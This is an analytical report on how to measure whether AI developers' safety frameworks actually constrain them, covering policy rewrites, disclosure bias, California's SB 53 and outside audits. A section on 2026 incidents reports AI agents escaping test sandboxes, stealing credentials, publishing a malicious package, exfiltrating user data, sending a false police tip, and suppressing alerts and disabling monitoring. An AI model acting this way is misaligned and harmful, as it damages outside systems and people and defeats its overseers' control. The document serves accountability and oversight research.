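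Four forecasts could easily favour one group by luck. If the policies kept reducing the error by the same amount, and the results varied about as much from question to question as they did here, a 95% interval would exclude zero after about 50 independent forecasts. Twelve companies with two major releases a year and four questions per release would provide 96 forecasts a year. But a company that breaks one promise is more likely to break others, so these forecasts would not be independent. If results for the same company had a correlation of 0.2, the 96 forecasts would be equivalent to about 40 independent ones (96/(1 + 7 × 0.2)). Each further year would add less, because the new forecasts would concern the same twelve companies. Reaching the equivalent of 50 independent forecasts would take 240 forecasts (240/(1 + 19 × 0.2)), or about two and a half years.

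## Promises that are easy to keep or easy to rewrite

A forecasting test can show whether policies are informative, but not whether they change what companies do. A company with a perfect record may have promised only what it already planned. The argument runs in four steps:

1. A company chooses which promises to make.
2. Breaking a public promise is embarrassing, so the company prefers promises that match its plans.
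3. The company carries out its plans and so keeps its promises.
4. It would have done the same without promising, so the constraint is zero.

A company might promise more than it plans to do, because it gets praise immediately and any embarrassment over a broken promise comes years later. But such a company would end up with a low fulfilment rate. A high rate could mean either that the promises changed what the company did or that they were easy to keep, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

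Political scientists have had the same argument about treaties. Governments comply with most of the treaties they sign, often with little enforcement, and some scholars concluded that enforcement matters less than people assume. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that governments mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it moves governments from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty gives each government more to gain from cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

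Suppose a country already plans to cut a pollutant by 10% and signs a treaty that requires a cut of 8%. It complies fully, but the treaty hasn't changed how much it cuts. If the treaty instead requires 30% and leads the country to cut 20%, the country is in breach, but the treaty has doubled the cut.

### Courts that avoid defeat

A weak court can look powerful by choosing its cases. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton point out that if judges avoid cases in which the government would defy them, the government will obey every ruling they make.

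Suppose citizens have 100 complaints against a government. The government doesn't mind losing 60 of them and would normally defy a ruling on the other 40. A timid court hears only the 60 and gets 100% compliance. A bolder court hears all 100 and rules against the government each time, and public pressure makes the government give way in 10 of the 40 hard cases. The bolder court gets only 70% compliance, but it is the only one that made the government do anything it didn't want to do.

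Some of the missing cases never reach the court, because people who expect to lose don't sue, so studying the court's decisions can't fully correct the error.

AI developers make a similar choice when they decide which dangers a policy covers. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required safeguards against risks from certain weapons and from AI that automates AI research. For cyberattacks, Anthropic promised only to keep assessing the risk, saying that the right threshold and safeguards weren't yet clear. That may have been true, but it left the policy with no rule on cyber safeguards that Anthropic could break.

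Researchers can correct for this by listing dangers independently of the policies and checking every company's conduct on each danger. They would also need to know which objections a company's safety staff considered raising but dropped because they expected to lose.

### When an easy promise becomes expensive

The main reply to the four-step argument is that a company's plans can change after it makes a promise. A promise that is easy to keep at first may become hard to keep when a competitor is about to launch. Even before then, outsiders may learn something about the company's plans from the promise.

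Let c be what the company loses by keeping the promise at a given moment rather than ignoring it, and let r be what it would lose if it were seen breaking the promise.

| Cost of keeping the promise | What the company does | Does the promise constrain it? |
|---|---|---|
| c is below zero | Keeps it, as it would have anyway | No |
| c is between zero and r | Keeps it because it promised | Yes |
| c is above r | Breaks it or rewrites it | Not fully, though it may cause some delay |

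Suppose a company has promised to wait for outside tests before each release, and breaking the promise would cost it $10 million in lost trust. In the first year, it isn't ready to launch before the tests finish, so waiting costs nothing. In the second year, waiting costs $6 million and the company waits. In the third year, waiting would cost $50 million and it doesn't wait. Observers who don't know the $10 million figure can infer from the second and third years that breaking the promise would cost the company between $6 million and $50 million, but they learn nothing about that cost from the first year.

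Anthropic's history fits this pattern. In the post announcing its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic wrote that its earlier policy had led it to develop stronger safeguards. To meet its "ASL-3" standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, it built more accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It turned on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it is somewhat credible because it makes abandoning the old policy harder to justify. Anthropic rewrote the policy for the next levels, where it expected the safeguards to be much more expensive and perhaps impossible to achieve alone.

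### Early signatories and chemical companies

The first White House signatories averaged 69% on the scorecard, against 45% for the September group, perhaps because the pledge was easy for them to keep. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The first group also had longer to publish evidence, but that is unlikely to explain the gap because both groups had more than 15 months.

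Being a leading developer probably explains the scores better than signing early does. The first group consisted of Inflection and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The six averaged 74%, while Inflection scored 37%, below the second group's average. This pattern is compatible with the researchers' suspicion, since leading developers may have been testing their models and publishing the results before anyone asked them to promise to.

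Scoring the same companies on documents from before July 2023 would test this. The pledge could explain at most nine points of the first group's later score if that group had already reached 60%, but as many as 49 points if it had been at 20%.

Researchers could make a better comparison in the chemical industry, because many companies stayed out of its voluntary programme and the US government collected data on both members and non-members. The industry's American trade association adopted the programme, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but at first faced no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

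*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to compare the plants of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. It adjusted for the toxicity of each chemical and for each plant's size and line of business. It found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

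Comparing rates of improvement avoids crediting the programme for companies that were already clean when they joined, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Members might have improved even more slowly without the programme, for example if they joined because they had the hardest problems to fix. Non-members might also have copied the members' methods. Still, anyone who looked only at members would have seen their emissions fall and might have credited Responsible Care. Researchers have no comparable inventory for AI developers that covers both companies that made a promise and companies that didn't.

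### Complying by changing the rule

A company that expects a promise to become too burdensome can rewrite it and comply with the new version. If rewriting the promise would lose the company less trust than breaking it, the company has reason to keep the original promise only while doing so is less burdensome than rewriting it.

The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, with version 3.0, adopted on 24 February 2026.

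| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards aren't ready | Use equivalent interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of comparable or stronger models | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't match |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Security good enough to stop thieves backed by a state, at minimum | Research projects on stronger security; protection against such thieves becomes a recommendation for the industry |
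| AI that could replace an entry-level researcher | A written case that the risks from a model with the wrong goals are acceptable | No separate threshold, though Risk Reports must discuss sabotage by AI |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, but would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic doesn't commit to the stricter safeguards alone in the first place |

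Anthropic's old promise to pause was less firm than many readers believed. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk. GovAI was less worried than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because of this clause and partly because it already thought a pause unlikely. A forecaster who shared that view would hardly have changed her forecast when the policy was rewritten in February 2026. The rewrite also left Anthropic's existing protections in place.

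Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible without help from governments or other companies. Anthropic added in the policy itself that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, although it acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

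Anthropic learned from experience that the tests were ambiguous. The other two reasons are about the disadvantages of acting alone, which critics had foreseen. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that policies like this "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." They got this right by considering the company's incentives rather than its wording. But a weaker text doesn't always mean weaker conduct. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Eadicicco reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models anyway.

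xAI removed the capability thresholds in its February 2025 draft from the final version that August. Stelling and colleagues found other changes too. In the draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, it wrote only that it "may" show qualified outsiders fuller versions of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases became "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. In xAI's defence, the earlier text was a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders, and the final version added a clear limit on how often a model may lie.

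*AI Safety Frameworks* (The AI Downside, 2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy that lets it loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards could achieve less. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce any adjustment, to loosen its requirements only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause better than an unconditional one, and the promise to announce an adjustment is easy to check. But if OpenAI used the clause, a scorer who looked only for broken or amended promises would find neither, because the policy already allows the change.

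Google DeepMind made a related change in version 3.0 of its framework, which allows it to consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies base their standards on each other's, one company that weakens its own also lowers the standard for the rest. The opposite worry is that a fixed standard penalises careful companies when others ignore it.

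### How to score an amendment

A scorer who uses only the latest policy rewards companies for deleting promises they were about to break. A scorer who uses only the original treats every improvement in the rules as a failure. Four practices avoid both errors:

1. *Use the text in force.* Score each decision against the policy that applied when the company made it.
2. *Score against the original as well.* Suppose a company makes 20 promises, keeps 17, breaks one and deletes two that its conduct would have broken. It has kept 17 of the 18 promises still in force (94%), but only 17 of the original 20 (85%).
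3. *Record the timing.* Count the days between the amendment and the next release that it affects.
4. *Require a change log.* The company should list every change and the reason for it. Scorers should also compare the texts themselves, since the company decides what to put in the log.

In 2024, Anthropic completed an evaluation three days late. It responded by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. An evaluation after four months would now meet the current promise but not the original one, which is why scores against both versions matter.

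Grok 4's two scores also differ, but because xAI released the model after the draft policy and before the final one. A scorer should record both that no final policy was in force and that the model exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone with standing access to the systems that handle model weights or the ability to request such access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The timing raises the question of whether the upcoming release prompted the change, but does not answer it.

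Anthropic's stated reason in the log was that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. That is plausible, but it would have been equally plausible months earlier. An outsider would want to know when Anthropic first made this analysis and whether the company would have failed the older standard on 22 May.

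Anthropic's log is unusually full and includes changes that strengthen its commitments and changes that weaken them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its outside trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the need to protect sensitive information. The same update required it to disclose when it had redacted a public report. Scoring the whole update as "stronger" or "weaker" would leave out most of this detail.

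The log is least helpful for the biggest change, version 3.0. Anthropic describes it there as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. As of late May 2026, Anthropic's website listed marked-up comparisons for several minor versions but none for version 3.0. A table showing each old promise alongside its replacement, or noting that it had none, would be readable even though a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might not be.

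### Learning or retreat

Axios reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the weakening of pause commitments at four companies as "moving the goalposts". Yet companies wrote their first policies before anyone had experience with them, so some of the rules were bound to be poor. Forbidding revision would keep the bad rules along with the good ones, and could lead companies to write vaguer policies from the start.

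Several kinds of evidence would help show whether a company revised a safety commitment because it learned something or because it was backing away from the commitment. A company that learned something should be able to name the new evidence and show that it had this evidence before making the change. Some of its revisions should make its own work harder. If it replaces one safeguard with another, outside testers should find that the new one works at least as well. A company that is backing away is more likely to change a rule just before the rule would have delayed a product, and to keep equally flawed rules that don't get in its way.

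By these standards, the longer evaluation interval looks mostly like learning if the later evaluations were more thorough, which readers could check by comparing the published results. Version 3.0 looks only partly like learning. Anthropic named its evidence that the thresholds were ambiguous and took on new reporting duties, but ambiguity alone doesn't explain why it made the strictest safeguards depend on its competitors. It could have kept the commitment and promised to continue treating unclear cases as dangerous, as it says it had done until then.

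GovAI defends the rewrite by arguing that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but Anthropic said this would have reduced its influence over safety. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. If it was never going to pause, dropping the promise openly was the most honest course. But GovAI also notes that the promise had made releasing a model without adequate protections more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. Dropping the promise removed that pressure, whether or not Anthropic would ever have paused.

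### Estimating constraint with few companies

The usual way to estimate what a company would have done without its policy is to use companies that didn't adopt one as a stand-in. Researchers measure the same conduct in both groups before and after adoption and subtract one change from the other:

constraint ≈ (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose companies that adopt a safety framework increase the time they give outside testers from four days per model to twelve, while companies that don't adopt one increase it from two days to seven. The adopters added eight days, but five of those may reflect an industry-wide trend, so the estimated effect of the framework is three days.

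This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the frameworks. That is doubtful for AI developers, because most of the leading ones adopted frameworks and the others differ from them in size, country and the power of their models. Non-adopters may also copy adopters, which would make the estimate too low. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and that some other companies have since built similar classifiers. A company may also improve its conduct in the months before it publishes a policy, so part of the effect would appear in the "before" measurement.

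The small number of companies would be a problem even if the groups were perfectly matched. Suppose researchers compare Anthropic's conduct after version 3.0 with that of eight other developers. If the rewrite had no effect and the nine were otherwise alike, Anthropic would still have a one in nine chance (11%) of showing the largest decline. Reducing that chance to the usual 5% threshold would take 19 comparison companies.

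There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight companies are the adopters. The probability that every adopter would improve more than every non-adopter by chance is therefore 1/70, or 1.4%. If just one adopter improved less than two of the non-adopters, a standard rank test would put the probability of a result at least this strong at 4/70, or 5.7%.

Researchers can partly get around the shortage of companies by comparing different dangers within one company, since its managers, budget and competitors are the same for each. GovAI notes that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons but still covers chemical and biological ones. Outside testers could attack Anthropic's models from before and after the change and measure how often each gives dangerous help in each area. If protection against nuclear misuse weakened while protection against biological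 misuse didn't, the old clause had probably constrained the company. If neither weakened, Anthropic may have been protecting its models for reasons that had little to do with the clause. However, Anthropic may have dropped the nuclear clause after concluding that the danger was small, and that conclusion could have weakened the protections even if the clause had never existed.

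## What disclosure, law and outside audits change

Companies decide much of what outsiders learn about their failures, and this disclosure bias can reverse how companies rank on safety. Suppose one developer has 40 safety failures in a year and another has 100. The first monitors its models closely, finds 80% of its failures and publishes them all. The second finds 10% and publishes half of them. The public record then shows 32 failures at the first company and five at the second, so the company with fewer failures appears to have more than six times as many.

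The number of failures on record is n × s × d, where n is the total number of failures, s is the share the company finds and d is the share of those it publishes. Dividing by s × d gives the true totals (32/0.8 = 40 and 5/0.05 = 100), but outsiders rarely know s or d. A law can raise d by requiring companies to report failures, but it does less to raise s because companies can't report failures they haven't found.

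### The incidents of 2026

*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) and *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describe several cases in which AI models reached external systems.

| What happened | When | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models under test, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped an isolated environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems | July | OpenAI, 21 July |
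| Three Claude models under test got into the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI agents sent data from internal training and testing to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded | Before 25 September | OpenAI, 25 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | Anthropic, by 10 October |
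| AI agents tried and failed to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, a research lab, by 10 October |

Transluce did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though it said they resembled other activity that it had traced to the company.

Anthropic's July disclosure is a clear example of the bias. Anthropic had told Claude in the test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. One model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious package in the public registry of Python software, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic found these incidents only after OpenAI's announcement led it to search its old transcripts.

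Someone counting public incidents would have recorded none of these break-ins on 20 July and three on 30 July, although they had begun in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so without the search the break-ins might never have become public. A fair scorer would mark Anthropic down for poor containment and for missing the problem for three months, and separately give it credit for searching and publishing.

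OpenAI didn't discover the Hugging Face break-in itself either. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the company has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 4% in 2,000 tests but 0.04% in 200,000. Developers that have published no such count may have had fewer incidents or may not have counted them.

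Developers that publish their failures can face legal pressure as a result. After the Hugging Face disclosure, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that California's lawsuit also used OpenAI's later publications against it, citing its finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

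If regulators pursue only the companies that publish their failures, other companies will have less reason to look for theirs. But California is also suing over what it says OpenAI withheld. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and of answering subpoenas with mostly public material. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has published technical and independent reports.

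### Points for paperwork

A scorecard based on documents can also reward companies for describing precautions rather than taking them. One employee might describe a precaution in two days, while a team of engineers might need six months to put it in place, so a company that wants a better score quickly will start with the description.

Anyone who had scored Anthropic's evaluations from the written instructions would have given it credit for keeping the models off the internet. California alleges something similar about OpenAI. It says the company assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If that's right, a scorecard based on documents would have given OpenAI points for untrue statements.

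Scorers can avoid this by giving credit for conduct only when there is a log, a test result or an outside witness.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers", which must write, publish and implement a safety framework. These developers are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

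Every frontier developer, including smaller ones, must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, according to the legal news site Regulatory Oversight. Only large developers have to include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and any involvement of third parties. Under this rule, a dispute like the one over Google's Deep Think would depend on whether the update was a substantial modification.

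Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies to failing to publish a required document or report an incident. Only the attorney general can sue.

Lawmakers had considered stricter rules. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits the annual third-party audits required by SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists amendments that lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Another limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This makes disclosure bias worse, because a company that catches a dangerous failure just in time may not have to report it, even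 though near misses reveal a lot about its precautions.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for requiring companies to disclose what they intend to do without verifying that they do it. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable. It describes an approach in which companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. But the checking is still weak, and the same analysis says California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

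CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law mostly mirror what the industry already does, while the strictest bills failed. Companies could comply fully with such a law without changing much, as countries can with shallow treaties. SB 53 does add one constraint, however, because a large developer can now be fined for ignoring rules it wrote.

### The missing risk tiers

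In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May as the policy that the law requires. As Forlini describes it, OpenAI undertakes there to assess each new model in four categories and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each. The categories are:

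- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

Each tier comes with its own safeguards, so the rating is supposed to determine what OpenAI does next.

OpenAI later released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards includes a tier in any category. OpenAI did publish ratings under its older Preparedness Framework, including the "Critical" rating for Astra. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

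OpenAI wrote that it would assign tiers, but its system cards don't contain any, and both facts are easy to check. OpenAI's reply is also incomplete, because the Preparedness Framework leaves out two of the four categories. The Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment of loss of control, and the framework also sets no thresholds for harmful manipulation. Astra's card reports alignment tests, which bear on loss of control, but they don't show which tier OpenAI would assign or which safeguards that tier would require.

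It is legally undecided whether this is a violation. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that what counts as violating a framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, and it is unclear whether it also had to publish them. It could argue that an equivalent assessment under another framework is enough. The maximum fine is also uncertain, because it would be $3 million if each release counts as one violation and $12 million if each missing tier does.

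The plain wording supports the Midas Project, at least on whether OpenAI has shown that it kept its promise. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their rules and that the law only requires them to follow those rules.

California has since subpoenaed OpenAI in a different matter, the state's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena on 30 September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

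The lawsuit followed on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) gives the suit's two grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition. The complaint's title page cites those laws but not SB 53, and neither Barmann nor Boone mentions the missing tiers. The suit therefore gives little indication of whether the Midas Project is right.

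### How a fine changes what companies promise

A fine makes breaking a promise more expensive, but SB 53's fine is small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, breaking a promise to wait for outside tests cost a company $10 million in lost trust. Adding a 50% chance of a $1 million fine raises the expected cost to $10.5 million. The fine changes the company's decision only if waiting would cost between $10 million and $10.5 million.

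A lawsuit can cost a company far more than a fine under SB 53. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, and a court could order the company to change how it tests models. The state is seeking these remedies under older laws, so a company that follows its SB 53 framework could still face them.

Making commitments legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a framework contains 20 precise promises, and the company has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. It should expect one violation a year. If its lawyers cut the list to five, it should expect one every four years, even if its conduct stays the same. Replacing "will" with "may" could have a similar effect. Either change would make the policy less useful to forecasters.

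Large developers can't avoid SB 53 by publishing no framework. Legal deadlines may have prompted some developers to publish longer frameworks, but scorers should check whether the number of firm commitments has also grown.

A company can also keep one framework for regulators and another for its own decisions. OpenAI uses the European Union's term "systemic risk" throughout the headings of its Frontier Governance Framework, which suggests it wrote the document partly for European law. There can be innocent reasons for keeping separate frameworks, since regulators may require different categories and rewriting an established internal process for each of them would be wasteful.

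Forecasting a company's decisions requires knowing which document it follows. A forecaster who relied on the Frontier Governance Framework would have wrongly expected tiers for all three releases, while one who relied on the Preparedness Framework, the internal policy, would have correctly expected ratings under that framework. Researchers should therefore score the two documents separately and record which one the company cites when it explains a decision.

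The Preparedness Framework's wording on safeguards had already led to a legal dispute before OpenAI published the second document. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. That clarification came too late for anyone who had used the policy to predict how OpenAI would handle that release.

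Legal pressure can also change which laws a company supports. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but in August 2026, after a hack, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have learned from the hack, and it may also have preferred rules that would bind its competitors too.

### Federal and European investigations

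The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Officials say the inquiry began before OpenAI's July disclosure. The New York Post reported that the agency was drafting orders that could compel companies to produce documents and executives to testify. As of 7 October, Brinsa had seen no report that the agency had sent the orders. The FTC had not announced any finding of wrongdoing.

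The FTC can act on a safety promise without an AI-specific law. It can treat a material statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and companies need a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. Telling customers that agents run in an isolated environment could be such a claim. The FTC's policy on unfair practices also mentions sellers who fail to generate critical information. A company that avoids looking for failures so that it has none to report might therefore still face legal risk, and that risk would work against disclosure bias.

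The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act may not apply to some of the conduct that outsiders find hardest to see.

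EU fines can be much larger than California's. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A fine of that size could outweigh the cost of delaying a model, but the prospect of one also gives the company more reason to word its promises carefully.

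### What an auditor can see

Someone scoring public documents can see that OpenAI announced a pause in August, but an auditor with access to the company could see which training runs stopped, when they stopped, and whether managers had already planned to stop them. Auditors can also examine unreleased models, read the messages in which staff objected to a decision, and find out how many tests were run to get a published count of failures. Release plans written before an incident would give some evidence of what the company would have done without its policy.

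An auditor can also estimate how many failures a developer has missed. Suppose the developer has found 80 failures in its logs. An auditor searches the same logs without seeing the developer's list and finds 50 failures, 40 of which are on the list. The developer has therefore found about 80% of the failures (40/50), so the total is about 100 (80/0.8). If only five of the auditor's 50 had been on the list, the developer would have found about 10%, and the total would be about 800. This method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to catch the same obvious failures, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

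Few companies have promised much on audits. In the SaferAI assessment, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

The result of an audit depends heavily on who chooses the auditor. Suppose each of five firms has a 30% chance of approving a company whose safeguards are inadequate. If a regulator picks one at random, the company has a 30% chance of passing. If the company can find out privately how each firm would decide and hire one that would approve, its chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), assuming the firms judge independently. A company that pays its auditor can also decline to rehire it.

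An audit's scope matters just as much. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had written instructions for isolated testing would have missed the open internet connection. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR that would cover all the transcripts of its incidents. That scope is much better, but it would still leave out incidents that Anthropic's own search had missed, unless METR could search other transcripts too.

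Disclosure bias can return if companies choose which audit reports to publish. Suppose 60 of 100 audits are favourable. If companies publish 50 of the favourable reports and only four of the other 40, then 93% of the published reports will be favourable, compared with 60% of all audits. Companies could prevent this by agreeing, before they know an auditor's conclusions, to publish them with redactions only for details that would help an attacker.

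METR has published a report on the Hugging Face incident, and the FTC plans to request information from METR for its inquiry. An evaluator's files could help the FTC establish what companies knew and when, but companies may show evaluators less if they expect a regulator to read the evaluators' notes. A legal right of access for auditors would reduce this problem, because companies could no longer decline to cooperate.

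### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, executives from several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

As of 5 December, the deadline was more than three weeks away, so there was time to save the wording and seal forecasts, as in the forecasting test. The promise specifies the companies, the action and the date, so whether each company has hired an auditor by then is a yes-or-no question, as long as the company identifies the auditor.

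The promise is clear but not very demanding. A company can fully keep it by signing a narrow contract on 30 December or by opening its logs to an experienced evaluator. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to start without a common standard.

In January, researchers should ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, the date of the contract, how it chose the auditor, which models and records the auditor can examine, and whether the auditor can publish without the company's approval. If all six have hired one, the fulfilment rate will be 100% and won't help to tell them apart, but differences in access and publication rights could.
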